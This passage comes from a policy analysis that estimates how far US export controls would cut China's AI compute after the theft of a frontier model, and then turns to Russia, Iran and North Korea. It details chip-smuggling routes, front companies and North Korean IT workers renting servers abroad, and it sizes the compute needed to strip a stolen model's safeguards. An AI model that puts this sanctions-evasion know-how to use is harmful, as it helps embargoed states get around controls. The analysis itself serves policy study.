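Memory production has less slack than processor production. A servicing ban would also affect CXMT, which Huawei needs for Chinese HBM. CXMT could protect its HBM output by making less ordinary memory, but it would lose sales at record prices, and Huawei's cheaper chips need ordinary memory too. A servicing ban could therefore reduce AI chip output through memory shortages sooner than through processor shortages.

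#### How fast the machines would fail

ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect unserviced tools to stop working within a year, but it is sceptical, with good reason.

The closest precedent dates from October 2022, when American rules barred US citizens and companies from supporting advanced Chinese fabs without a licence. American toolmakers withdrew engineers from some of these fabs. Four years later, SMIC is making more advanced chips than before, presumably partly with American etching, deposition and inspection machines. Either those machines needed less servicing from their manufacturers than people assumed, or somebody else serviced them.

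The precedent is weaker evidence about scanners, because ASML never left China. Chinese companies also have better substitutes for American etching machines than for Dutch scanners. A ban that removed ASML and Tokyo Electron together would be harder for China to withstand than the 2022 restrictions.

If foreign toolmakers left China, most of the people who service their tools would stay. ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit field engineers in China, and toolmakers often use local subcontractors. The fabs could hire these people directly, probably at higher pay. They would lose access to ASML's software updates and technical support, and to the specialists who fly in for the most difficult repairs.

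Spare parts are the greater weakness. Chinese fabs could turn to a domestic laser maker, Beijing RSLaser, or to unauthorised vendors that copy leaked designs, but poorly fitting substitutes could lower yields. It is unclear whether Cymer and Gigaphoton would have to stop supplying lasers for machines that ASML could no longer service. ChinaTalk expects the administration to enforce no more than the minimum, though a theft might make it stricter.

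A fab with notice of a ban can stock up on parts. Chinese buyers stocked up on scanners before the Dutch controls and on HBM in December 2024. The MATCH Act would give them five to ten months' notice. If officials extended the deadline, the House version would require them to describe how they were preventing stockpiling, but only for the tools and components on the official list. After a theft, Commerce could try to prevent stockpiling by acting without notice, but this would cause a sharper quarrel with the Dutch.

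Beijing would also try to keep the engineers working. In 2026 China adopted decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so ASML might have to break either American or Chinese law. ASML could afford to lose its service revenue from China, usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, but Beijing could also penalise its remaining sales there.

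The fabs have local engineers and stocks of parts, so a loss of about a tenth of advanced output in the first year seems more plausible than a collapse. The gross loss of AI chips would then be between zero and 88,000 H100e, and probably nearer zero. Nobody outside the fabs knows how many spare parts they hold, so a much faster decline is possible. Long delays in deliveries of both Ascends and Huawei phones would be a sign of such a decline, which inspectors could not see happening.

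### Whether a ban would speed up copying

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that further restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times, makes the most specific version of this argument. Graphein expects a servicing ban to send ASML's machines in China to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make scanners, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. This is one anonymous expert's forecast, and no evidence has emerged of a plan to transfer the machines.

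China can already take apart one of its 340 scanners and lose less than 0.3 per cent of its machines, but a ban would make copying them more attractive. A machine without official parts is worth less intact, and a fab that has lost ASML's support no longer has to worry about offending ASML. A ban would also make experienced engineers easier to hire, and they may be more useful than the hardware, because the hardest part of copying a scanner is making thousands of precise components work together.

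John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, replies that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry whatever the Dutch do. Bernstein's estimates partly support him. They show Chinese suppliers' share of toolmaking sales in China rising from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, while Chinese fabs were still buying foreign tools in huge numbers. But controls also tightened during those years, so nobody can say how much of the increase would have happened without the tighter controls.

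The House version of the MATCH Act would treat every Chinese toolmaker as a restricted facility to limit copying. Aishengna could not legally import foreign lasers or optics, which would slow it down if it still depends on them. The rule would do little to stop it from getting a used scanner from a fab in the same city.

A stolen model would be out of date long before a copied scanner entered volume production. Copying matters over a longer period, because a ban on new scanners would also take that long to begin reducing China's output of AI chips. In Epoch AI's rapid-expansion scenario, Chinese factories start 2 million wafers of ordinary and high-bandwidth memory a month by the end of 2030. If each wafer needs ten immersion exposures, which is a guess, that would take about 220 scanners at the speed assumed above. China would have to import most of them, build them itself, or take them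 from its existing fleet and make fewer other chips. A ban on imports would therefore make the expansion much more expensive unless Chinese scanners were ready by then, and Dassen objects that the ban would help China get them ready.

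## Adding up the measures month by month

A control announced on the day a theft is discovered removes no compute that day. Officials have to write it, companies may get time to comply, allies may have to agree, and the thief can keep using its existing stock. These delays range from days to years, while a stolen model is worth having for ten months at most.

### From announcement to lost compute

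The delay before a control starts to remove compute is roughly

$$T = T_{\text{draft}} + T_{\text{grace}} + T_{\text{allies}} + T_{\text{stock}} + T_{\text{make}} + T_{\text{install}}$$

The first three terms cover drafting, grace periods and allied consent. *T*<sub>stock</sub> is how long supplies already in China last, *T*<sub>make</sub> is the time it takes to turn the restricted item into a finished chip, and *T*<sub>install</sub> is the time from then until the chip would have been running. The sum is slightly too high when stages overlap, for example when diplomats negotiate while lawyers draft the rules.

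Drafting alone can take a year. BIS issued its first chip rules on 7 October 2022 and an update on 17 October 2023, which took effect on 17 November, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). In Welch and Schneider's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (2024), Greg Allen of CSIS attributes the pace to the need for federal agencies, American companies and allied governments to accept the text, which by December 2024 ran to more than 200 pages. The remote-access rule came about 18 months after BIS gave up on the AI Diffusion Rule, and WilmerHale sees signs that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

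BIS can also act within days by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular product now needs a licence. Triolo recounts in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* that BIS used such letters in April 2025 to stop Nvidia, AMD and Intel selling chips it had previously allowed. The November 2026 rule lets BIS do the same for a suspect data centre. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so letters work well for AI chips, which have two or three important sellers, but badly against smuggling, which involves hundreds of sellers.

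Grace periods vary as much as drafting times. The Diffusion Rule gave companies four months to comply, but BIS dropped it before that period ended. The memory rule of December 2024 allowed 29 days. The remote-access rule allowed 30 days for shipments already on their way and 90 for data centres with existing Chinese customers. Sellers sometimes act before a rule takes effect. In early November, Nvidia told data-centre operators that non-Chinese companies had to make up 51 per cent of their business, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*.

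#### Buying ahead

Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of memory to China in December 2024, the month of the 29-day delay. If Huawei got 80 per cent of them and lost a fifth of those in packaging, it had enough for 560,000 Ascend 910Cs, or about 430,000 H100e. Dylan Patel told Welch and Schneider that the reason for the delay was commercial, since Nvidia, Google and Amazon no longer wanted memory of that generation and Samsung could not easily have sold it elsewhere. The shipments also postponed the shortage. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI later estimated that it lasted through most of 2026.

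Chinese fabs bought tools in the same way. Patel said that after the October 2022 rules China's share of the big toolmakers' sales rose from around 30 per cent to the high 40s. Allen said that by late 2024 Chinese buyers had acquired three to five years' worth of equipment, faster than they could install it. Patel and colleagues say that Japan and the Netherlands gave buyers extra time by matching new American controls six months later or never, and that Japanese toolmakers charged more for rushed orders in the meantime. Allen thought that buyers intended much of the stockpiled equipment for 2025 to 2027. The stockpile may therefore be smaller now, and a ban in 2027 might affect production sooner than one in 2024 would have.

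Some early purchases were unrelated to controls. RAND's commentary *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) notes that DeepSeek acquired a cluster of 10,000 A100s before the 2022 rule. DeepSeek's parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, had been building up its chips since 2015 to run larger experiments, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. In the year between the 2022 and 2023 rules, Chinese companies legally bought A800s and H800s totaling another 155,000 H100e.

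#### Production and installation

JP Morgan allows eight months for an Ascend 910C: six to make the processor and two to package and assemble it. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* compares that with 90 to 100 days for a similar processor at TSMC. SMIC's slowness helps a thief in one respect, because on the day a control stops new wafers, SMIC has six months' worth of unfinished ones, and most of them will still become chips.

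Withholding a chipmaking machine takes longer to reduce the supply of AI chips than withholding a wafer. CXMT began installing equipment at its Shanghai fab in the second half of 2026 and expects volume production in 2027. If a machine takes six to twelve months to reach full use, and a memory wafer takes five more months to end up in a finished chip, the loss of a machine due in January 2027 would first reduce China's output of AI chips between December 2027 and mid-2028.

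Substitutes are also slow to arrive. Huawei needed at least two years to redesign its first Ascend 910 and have it made in China, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The replacement shares below therefore start low and rise.

#### When shortages became visible

Chinese companies' complaints give a rough check on these lags. In September 2025, nearly three years after the first chip rule, Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips had delayed its next model. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* found in May 2026 that compute shortages were holding back Chinese developers, and cited an estimate that OpenAI had about as much compute as China's whole AI industry. The next month Feith told the Senate that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had publicly called limited access to chips their main constraint.

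The effects of the memory rule appeared sooner, but still took well over a year. Liang's *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026) reported that the chip had sold out by late August 2026, 21 months after the rule. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported that its price had risen by over 20 per cent since January. Shortages may have begun before anyone reported them, and demand for AI was growing fast, so these dates don't give an exact lag. But they make it hard to believe that a new control on memory or tools would hurt within weeks.

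| Measure | Delay from law and diplomacy | Delay from stocks and production | First lost compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing chip licences | Days, plus a month for goods in transit | Almost none | 1 to 2 months |
| Refusing remote-access licences | Days to 3 months | None | 1 to 3 months |
| Enforcement against smuggling | 3 to 12 months | Weeks | 4 to 12 months |
| Memory and its materials | 1 to 6 months | 2 to 6 months, once stocks are gone | 3 to 12 months |
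| Servicing | Up to 10 months | Spare parts and unfinished wafers | 9 to 24 months |
| New tools | Up to 10 months | Uninstalled machines, then 11 to 17 months | 1 to 3 years |

### The combined estimate

Suppose the US government discovers on 1 January 2027 that China has stolen a frontier model, and decides the same day to use every measure. The table below estimates how much computing power China would lose after 3, 12 and 36 months. The estimates are illustrative because several inputs are guesses. Each cell gives the gross loss, the share China replaces and the net loss. Losses are in thousands of H100e.

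| Measure | 3 months | 12 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip licences | 28, 10%, **25** | 151, 30%, **106** | 481, 60%, **192** |
| Remote access | 258, 20%, **206** | 516, 40%, **310** | 1,204, 60%, **482** |
| Enforcement | None | 75, 30%, **53** | 376, 50%, **188** |
| Memory | None | 53, 50%, **27** | 500, 75%, **125** |
| New tools | None | None | 200, 50%, **100** |
| Servicing | None | 29, 80%, **6** | 400, 50%, **200** |
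| Total without double counting | **About 230** | **About 500** | **About 1,060** |

The remote-access figure at 12 months shows how the cells work. Without a theft, BIS is assumed to license a quarter of the rentals within its rule and to read the exception for recommender systems broadly. Refusing everything would then stop another 516,000 H100e, about half of the 1.03 million that ChinaTalk thought China was renting at the end of 2025. If Chinese companies replace 40 per cent of that, they recover 206,000 and lose

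$$516{,}000 \times (1 - 0.4) \approx 310{,}000 \text{ H100e}$$

That is 11 per cent of the 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's count. China's total has grown since then, so the percentage is now smaller. Under today's rules, China might have about 5.1 million H100e at the end of 2027. It has around 3 million at home, would keep 0.8 million of its rentals and would add nearly 1.3 million if Huawei repeats its 2026 output. The remote-access loss is 6 per cent of that projected total, and the whole package removes about 10 per cent.

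The other rows rest on these assumptions:

- **Licences.** Nvidia has an even chance of resuming sales at its autumn pace. The earlier estimate used one in four, but Nvidia has since reinstated Jensen Huang. The ban starts to reduce deliveries after a month.
- **Remote access at other dates.** Operators have cut off half the affected customers after three months. By the end of 2029 China would have been renting the 2.8 million H100e that IFP forecast for the end of 2027.
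- **Enforcement.** After six months the government closes routes that carry 70 per cent of the trade. Smugglers win back 30 per cent of that in the first year, so smuggling falls by about half.
- **Memory.** Smuggling of stacks halves after six months, and a ban on materials cuts Chinese HBM by a fifth. Chinese HBM would otherwise have supported 400,000 H100e in 2027 and a million in each of the next two years.
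- **Tools and servicing.** The MATCH Act fails, and the allies agree to a ban after eight months. In 2028 and 2029 the lack of new tools costs China a tenth of its chips with Chinese HBM, and the lack of servicing costs it a fifth.

The 36-month column is much less reliable than the others because it depends on Washington keeping every measure in place for three years. Two recent measures did not last even 12 months. The H20 restriction of April 2025 lasted three months. The Affiliates Rule, in force from 29 September 2025, lasted six weeks, according to Swanson (2025), in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*.

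#### Removing double counting

At 36 months, memory, tools and servicing have net losses of 125,000, 100,000 and 200,000 H100e. Adding them would give 425,000, but most of these are the same chips. A finished accelerator needs both a processor and memory, so

$$\text{chips} = \min(\text{processors},\ \text{sets of memory})$$

If a lack of adhesive stops CXMT from stacking a fifth of its memory, Huawei has a fifth fewer sets and some processors left over. A tool ban that stops SMIC from making those spare processors causes no further loss. The same applies inside CXMT, where a scanner shortage limits how many wafers it can make, an adhesive shortage limits how many it can stack, and the tighter limit determines output. The total therefore includes only the largest of the three losses, which is memory at 12 months and servicing at 36. This slightly understates the loss, because smuggled stacks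 add to CXMT's output and losing them should count separately. The true figure at 36 months lies between 200,000 and 425,000.

Another interaction makes the total too low, because the measures that limit replacement add more to the package than their own rows show. Under the assumed replacement shares, China finds about 250,000 H100e in the first year to make up for lost licences and rentals. Judging by the H20 ban, extra smuggling might supply 88,000 of that. Most of the remaining 160,000 or so would have to come from American data centres, which the remote-access rule does not cover. If Washington cut off China's access to those as well, the net loss after a year could rise from 500,000 to about 660,000. Halving the extra smuggling would add another 40,000 or so.

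#### Varying the weakest inputs

The two inputs that matter most are how lenient BIS would have been about rentals without a theft and how much of the lost rental capacity China replaces. The next table shows the total net loss after 12 months for different values of both, with the other rows unchanged.

| What BIS would have done without a theft | 20% replaced | 40% replaced | 80% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
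| Refuse every licence | 190,000 | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| License a quarter | 370,000 | 320,000 | 230,000 |
| License a quarter, with a broad exception | 600,000 | 500,000 | 290,000 |
| License three-quarters | 730,000 | 600,000 | 320,000 |

The result ranges from 190,000 to 730,000 H100e, or about 4 to 14 per cent of China's compute. The amount China rents is also uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates it at 670,000 to 9 million H100e, with the low end more likely. The remote-access loss would fall from 310,000 to about 170,000 H100e if China rents 670,000, and would be far larger if it rents 9 million.

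Every combination in the table removes less than a fifth of China's compute within a year. The loss could reach a fifth only if another assumption were wrong, for example if unserviced machines failed much faster than the evidence from 2022 suggests.

### What arrives during the exploitation window

Within an exploitation window of one to ten months, restrictions on new tools would have no effect and restrictions on servicing almost none. Enforcement and memory controls might begin to matter towards the end of a long window. Only the two licensing measures remove compute early on, and the one covering remote access accounts for nine-tenths of the compute lost at three months.

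None of these measures affects a short training run to remove safeguards, or a hacking or intelligence team that needs at most 400 H100e, because China would still have almost 4 million H100e after three months of the full package.

Heavy further training is more vulnerable to these measures. For a very large model, it needs about 110,000 H100e for a month. Refusing remote-access licences would push about twice that much work off foreign servers in the first three months, and much of that work is training, which needs the same fast chips. The thief could still go ahead by giving the stolen model priority, but companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance would then have to postpone their own models, so Beijing would have to decide whose work to delay. Refusing chip licences would deny only about 25,000 H100e more in that time.

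A national chatbot on a very large model needs 170,000 to 700,000 H100e. China has enough at home, but companies that have just lost their rented servers will be less willing to hand over chips. Running all of China's AI services on such a model could take 5 million H100e, more than the country has even under today's rules, so tighter controls would not be the cause of that shortfall.

AI research loses something at any scale. In the earlier example, a stolen model gave the thief four months of extra progress over a six-month window, and losing a tenth of its compute from the first day reduced that to just over three. But the package takes a year to remove a tenth. Over the first six months the average loss is about 5 per cent. If experiments bear it in proportion, the speed-up is

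$$\frac{1}{0.5/0.95 + 0.5/5} \approx 1.60$$

and the thief gains 3.6 months instead of four. The full package therefore costs it less than two weeks of progress. The cost would be higher if Beijing protected other users at the expense of research, and close to nothing if it did the opposite.

The slow measures matter more for the next theft. A tool ban imposed in 2027 would do little to limit China's use of a model stolen that year, but it would reduce what China could do with one stolen in 2029. It would also limit China's use of anything lasting it learned from the first model, since applying those lessons takes compute.

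### Tightening now or holding measures back

If the slow measures must start years before they are useful, Washington could impose them now rather than wait for a theft. But it could then no longer use them as a threat, because a state already under every control would lose no further compute by stealing a model.

The trade-off is easy to write down. Let *p* be the chance that Washington detects a theft and identifies the thief, *q* the chance that it then tightens controls, and *r* the chance that it would tighten them without a detected theft. If Beijing steals, the chance of tighter controls is *pq* + (1 − *p*)*r*. If it does not, the chance is *r*. The theft therefore adds an expected penalty of

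$$p\,(q - r) \times L$$

where *L* is the loss that tighter controls would cause. Once the controls are in place, *q* and *r* are both 1 and the penalty is zero.

Suppose *p* is 0.5 and *L* is 500,000 H100e. If Beijing thinks Washington has a 60 per cent chance of acting after a theft and a 40 per cent chance of acting without one, the expected penalty is only 50,000 H100e. If it puts those chances at 90 and 10 per cent, the penalty is 200,000 H100e. The penalty depends equally on both chances, so it is just as important to convince Beijing that Washington won't act if there is no theft.

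The record since 2025 makes both hard to believe. Washington tightened controls several times when no weights had been stolen, which suggests a high *r*. It also withdrew controls under pressure. Feith says the administration shelved the Affiliates Rule after Beijing threatened retaliation, so Beijing may expect to bargain its way out of a penalty, which lowers *q* and shortens the penalty. The reversals do help by showing that Washington can lift a control, because a penalty that could never end would give the thief no reason to change its behaviour afterwards.

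#### The case for tightening everything

Advocates of full tightening have a strong argument based on timing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* points out that a fixed performance limit excludes more computing power with each new generation of chips, and that a generation takes two or three years to reach users. A control therefore becomes more useful the longer it is in place. A government that waits to tighten controls until it catches a thief loses that time, and it may never catch one.

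They also argue for denying China compute whether or not it steals a model. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* says that more chips would help Chinese developers compete abroad and free Huawei's scarce chips for export. Feith adds that relaxing the controls would only subsidise China's drive for self-sufficiency. On this view, being able to threaten a cutoff is a poor reason to let Chinese users keep renting half a million H100e.

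#### The case against

Critics doubt that the benefits are real. Triolo says that nobody did a cost-benefit analysis of the 2022 controls, and that Chinese models and chips have kept improving under them. He says the controls also cost American toolmakers revenue and removed the engineers who could see what was happening inside Chinese fabs. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that scarcity pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. RAND replies in a commentary that all developers look for efficiency, that a shortage of chips also limits the experiments that produce it, and that small start-ups would lead the field if scarcity helped. RAND seems right about efficiency, but its reply doesn't address the lost revenue and visibility that Triolo describes.

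Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, for reasons beyond smuggling. If so, the threat of more controls will not worry Beijing much. Beijing could also respond to either policy by restricting exports of rare earths. It began requiring export licences for seven of them in April 2025.

#### Which measures suit a threat

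The measures differ in how well they work as threats, largely because of stockpiling. A public threat to cut off memory, tools or spare parts prompts Chinese companies to stockpile them, as the month's notice did in December 2024. By the time Washington carried out the threat, its target would have years of supplies. These measures also take effect too late to deny a thief the benefit of a stolen model, and their effects are hard to reverse, since a fab that has replaced a foreign supplier may not go back. If Washington wants them at all, it has good reason to impose them early and with as little notice as possible.

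Rented compute is different because nobody can stockpile it. Washington can cut it off within about three months and restore it by granting licences again. Of the available measures, this one would deny China the most compute in the first year. Refusing chip licences has some of the same advantages, although buyers can hoard chips. The drawback of holding these two measures in reserve is that China keeps using the compute in the meantime, including for its own frontier models.

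Congress could make such a threat more believable by passing a law that ends the licences automatically once the government certifies a theft, with a way to restore them later. That would raise *q* without raising *r*. Most of the chip bills before Congress in December 2026 would tighten controls whether or not a theft occurs.

BIS will settle much of this when it rules on the licence applications due by 17 February 2027. If it refuses them all, China loses the compute and Washington has little left to threaten to take away. If it grants some, it could keep the licences short and state publicly that it would end them after a theft.

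## Applying the method to Russia, Iran and North Korea

More than four-fifths of the compute that China would lose in the first year of a full crackdown consists of licensed chips and rented servers. Russia, Iran and North Korea have very little of either to lose. Washington has had a policy of refusing licences for Russia since February 2022, according to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*, and its embargoes on the other two are much older. None of the three makes advanced AI chips, so the formula used for China shrinks to the installed base, smuggled chips and rented capacity:

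$$C(t) \approx B + S(t) + R(t)$$

Chinese accelerators are a possible addition, since Chinese companies can sell them whether or not Washington approves.

### What Russia has

The broadest count of Russia's chips comes from T1, a Russian IT company. CNews' *«Т1»: Вычислительной инфраструктурой для ИИ обеспечена только каждая десятая организация* (2026) reports T1's estimate that Russia has the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s in commercial data centres and about 8,000 on companies' own premises. An A100 equals about 0.315 H100e, so the total is around 5,700 H100e, or 0.2 per cent of what China has at home.

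Trade records suggest that this is too low. Bloomberg's *An Indian Pharma Firm Is Sending Nvidia Chips to Russia at War* (2024) found that Shreya Life Sciences, a drugmaker in Mumbai, exported 1,111 Dell servers to Russia between April and August 2024. Specifications show that 998 of them contained H100s, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. At eight chips per server, that is nearly 8,000 H100s, more than T1's figure for the whole country. T1 may have used a lower conversion rate from H100s to A100s, or missed government machines. The server maker Fplus says the state sector accounted for 50 to 60 per cent of Russia's AI server purchases in 2025, according to CNews' *В России за год продано серверов для ИИ на 60 миллиардов* (2026).

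In the same article, the manufacturer Yadro estimates that Russia spent about 60 billion roubles on AI servers that year, and Fplus estimates 30 to 40 billion. At 76 roubles to the dollar, the estimates range from $400 million to $790 million. At the price of Shreya's servers, about $270,000 each, Russia could have bought 12,000 to 23,000 H100s. It probably got less computing power than that, because many Russian users choose weaker chips. At one cloud provider, 63 per cent of companies use Nvidia's A4000, a workstation card, according to Kommersant's *Спрос на ИТ-инфраструктуру с графическими процессорами вырос в России в 6 раз*.

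Adding the top of that range to the 2024 shipments gives about 30,000 H100e. A reasonable range for Russia is therefore 6,000 to 30,000 H100e, at most 1 per cent of China's domestic total.

No reliable current figure exists for Sberbank or Yandex, Russia's main AI developers, because Russian companies keep information about their data centres confidential. Bryanski reports in *Kazakhstan boosts AI cooperation with Russia, which is hungry for advanced US* that Russia trains its models on supercomputers it built with older Nvidia chips before the war in Ukraine. Tom's Hardware reports that Sberbank also uses stockpiled Western chips and some Chinese ones.

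Russia's installed base is less secure than China's. Bryanski reports that Ukrainian drones targeted Russian data centres and supercomputers in 2026. Export controls make it harder for Russia to replace any chips that drones destroy.

Russia appears to own far fewer AI chips than its plans call for. Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* described a proposal for up to ten supercomputers by 2030, each with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s, or at least 100,000 in total if all ten were built. In March 2025, a vice-president of the telecoms company Rostelecom said that Russia needed 70,000 graphics processors by 2030 but had only about 10,000 in its data centres, according to www1.ru's *AI Market in Russia Lacks Video Cards* (2025). Domestic factories will not make up the shortfall, because Russia's target for 2030 is 65-nanometre chips, a generation that the leading chipmakers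 reached in the mid-2000s.

### How servers reach Russia

Two Russian trading companies, Main Chain and I.S, imported Shreya's shipments, which Bloomberg valued at $300 million. That averages about $34,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. An H100 alone cost about that much at release. If the declared values are right, Russia paid little or no premium in 2024. The exports were legal under Indian trade rules, according to TechSpot.

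The US Treasury sanctioned Shreya three days after Bloomberg published its findings. In *Treasury Takes Aim at Third-Country Sanctions Evaders and Russian Producers* (2024), the department accused the company of sending Russia hundreds of shipments since 2023, including AI servers, worth "tens of millions of dollars". That would buy at most about 370 servers at the average price, a third of Bloomberg's number. Treasury may have counted only the shipments it could prove.

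The sanctions partly spared Shreya's main business, because OFAC, the Treasury office that administers them, still permits trade in its medicines. Business Standard reports that India had become Russia's second-largest supplier of critical goods, and that an American official told reporters the wider round of sanctions was partly a warning to other countries. India has its own export controls on some advanced chips. But its government has not confirmed any AI chip smuggling operation like those in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*.

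Hong Kong is the other main route, and Treasury's account shows how quickly sellers there replace a blacklisted company. The Sinno group had supplied Russian defence buyers through a firm called Allparts, which went on the Entity List in April 2023. A week earlier, someone had registered a new company, Align, which then sold the same kinds of goods. The goods were mostly weapons components, but a seller of AI servers could do the same.

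A more recent case involves Runli, a reseller in the Chinese city of Foshan. TechRadar reports that the firm WireScreen found dozens of advertisements for restricted chips on Runli's Russian-language Telegram channel. On 12 October 2026, Runli offered 80 servers with eight Nvidia B300s each, supposedly in Malaysia, for delivery through Hong Kong. The servers would provide 1,600 H100e, increasing T1's total for Russia by more than a quarter. Trade records show that Runli has sent servers and semiconductors to Russian companies, including a military supplier, but do not identify the processors. WireScreen could not confirm that any restricted Nvidia chips had reached Russia.

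Runli told its followers on 19 November that stock in Malaysia "no longer guarantees the possibility of legal re-export". BIS's new rule took effect that day and covers even transfers within Malaysia. Malaysian customs had already seized 72 servers in June and 30 in October, according to Outlook India, though officials have not named the October shipment's destination.

| Source | Quantity | H100e | What the evidence shows |
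|---|---|---|---|
| Shreya, April to August 2024 | 1,111 servers | 8,000 to 8,900 | Trade records; US sanctions |
| Runli's offer, October 2026 | 80 servers | 1,600 | Advertisement only |
| All parallel imports, 2026 | Tens of servers | 80 to 2,000 | A supplier's statement |
| Kazakh cluster | Up to 300 servers | 6,000 | Order announced; no known Russian customer |

The third row comes from CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026). A Russian supplier, citing figures from Kodik, says that parallel imports of AI servers (purchases without the manufacturer's consent) fell from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026, while delivery times rose from two months to six. The H100e range runs from ten H100 servers to 99 B300 servers.

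Prices support suppliers' claim that stock is scarce, though suppliers have an interest in saying so. Dedicated AI servers cost an average of 2.3 million roubles ($30,000) a month to rent in early 2026, up 64 per cent in a year, according to CNews' *«Гигант — Компьютерные системы»: GPU-серверы становятся дефицитом из-за спроса на ИИ* (2026).

Controls aimed at China may have already done much to restrict Russia's access to computing power. OODA Loop's *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China* cites a Reuters report that the price there had nearly doubled, partly because a crackdown had cut supply on the black market. Russian buyers get many of their servers from the same resellers and have to outbid Chinese companies for them. At $1 million, a B300 server costs about $50,000 per H100e, roughly 50% more than Shreya's servers.

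### Chinese chips and foreign data centres

Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said in May 2026 that he hoped to run its GigaChat model on Chinese chips. According to Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model* (2026), Sberbank would be competing with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba for Huawei's Ascends. A person familiar with Gref's talks in China told Reuters that they were inconclusive. In its *Methodology* (2026), Epoch AI assigns every Ascend to a Chinese owner because it has found no evidence of significant sales abroad.

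Some Chinese chips have reached Russia. The state bank VTB is testing a cluster of them in place of Nvidia's, although its executive Vadim Kulik said it was hard to find, test and import Chinese technology on an industrial scale. He did not say how many chips the bank had. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* argues that even Russia's most capable private companies now build their AI on Chinese foundations. That may well be true of software and models, but it does not show that China is supplying much hardware. As long as Huawei cannot meet demand in China, each Ascend chip it sells to Russia leaves one fewer for its Chinese customers.

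Russia could gain more computing power by renting it abroad. A new Russian decree lets companies use foreign data centres with the security services' permission. In November, Kazakhstan's president told Vladimir Putin that Sberbank and Yandex were welcome in the Kazakh market. A month earlier, the Kazakh company Freedom Holding had announced an order for up to 300 B300 servers, which would provide about 6,000 H100e, roughly T1's figure for all of Russia. Freedom's owner renounced his Russian citizenship and cut business ties with Russia in 2022, and there is no evidence that he plans to rent to Russian companies.

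American rules would limit such an arrangement. The remote-access rule covers companies from 22 countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The rule still lets these companies share up to a threshold of 222 B300s at one data centre, though other sanctions may forbid that. Those chips are equivalent to 555 H100e, more than a hacking team needs for a model ten times the size of Mistral Large 4.

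Washington has much less power over rentals inside China. Republic World's *US-Blacklisted Chinese University Buys Nvidia H200 AI Chips Through Domestic Suppliers* describes procurement records that Reuters found for Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research and has been on the Entity List since 2001. Its cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts, for about $66,000 each, for servers with eight H200s apiece. If American rules cannot stop this university from renting H200s, they are unlikely to stop a Russian or North Korean customer that Beijing tolerates.

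If each contract covered one server, the price was about $9,500 a month. Three such servers have enough memory to run Mistral Large 4 for the 100-person hacking team described earlier, and would cost about $28,000 a month. The model ten times larger would need 28 servers, which would cost about $265,000 a month.

### Iran and North Korea

No credible public total exists for the AI chips in Iran or North Korea. Any figure in H100e would be a guess, even if it were scaled from Russia's total by population or national income.

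Official announcements can give a false sense of precision. An Iranian claim about a new supercomputer would need a chip model, a quantity and evidence of delivery before it could enter the count. A stated speed is not enough, because it depends on the precision of the arithmetic, and supercomputer rankings use 64-bit. Tom's Hardware put a machine with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s at about half an exaflop (an exaflop is a million trillion operations per second) in 64-bit arithmetic. The same machine would do 20 to 30 exaflops in 8-bit, so confusing the two could change an estimate about fiftyfold. A research paper may show that North Korean researchers can train a model, but it is weak evidence of the country's computing capacity because they may have used a foreign colleague's computers.

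North Korea has an unusual way to reach computers abroad, through the IT workers it places in other countries and in remote jobs, often under false identities. A worker who can pass as a Chinese or Russian programmer could rent a server under that identity, or persuade a local company to rent it. This is an inference from how those workers find jobs, and it doesn't show how often they do this. But the charges would be small enough to look like an ordinary software company's bill.

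For both countries, the useful question is whether they can get a handful of servers. One B300 server has 2,304 gigabytes of memory. With Mistral Large 4 loaded, it has room for about 600 conversations of 20,000 tokens each, enough for 60 people with ten sessions each. Runli advertised one such server to Russian customers in September.

An embargo would have to stop every attempt to buy one. If the authorities intercept a share *i* of attempts, and attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *k* gets through is

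$$1 - i^{\,k}$$

Even if the authorities stop 80 per cent of attempts, a buyer who tries ten times has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one server. The odds would be lower if the buyer relied on one broker for all ten attempts, since one arrest could end them all, and higher if the buyer already had a server before the theft.

### What tighter controls could still remove

The next table compares Russia's compute with the needs worked out earlier. The ranges cover models from the size of Mistral Large 4 to ten times that size.

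| Use of a stolen model | H100e needed | If Russia has 5,700 H100e | If Russia has 30,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
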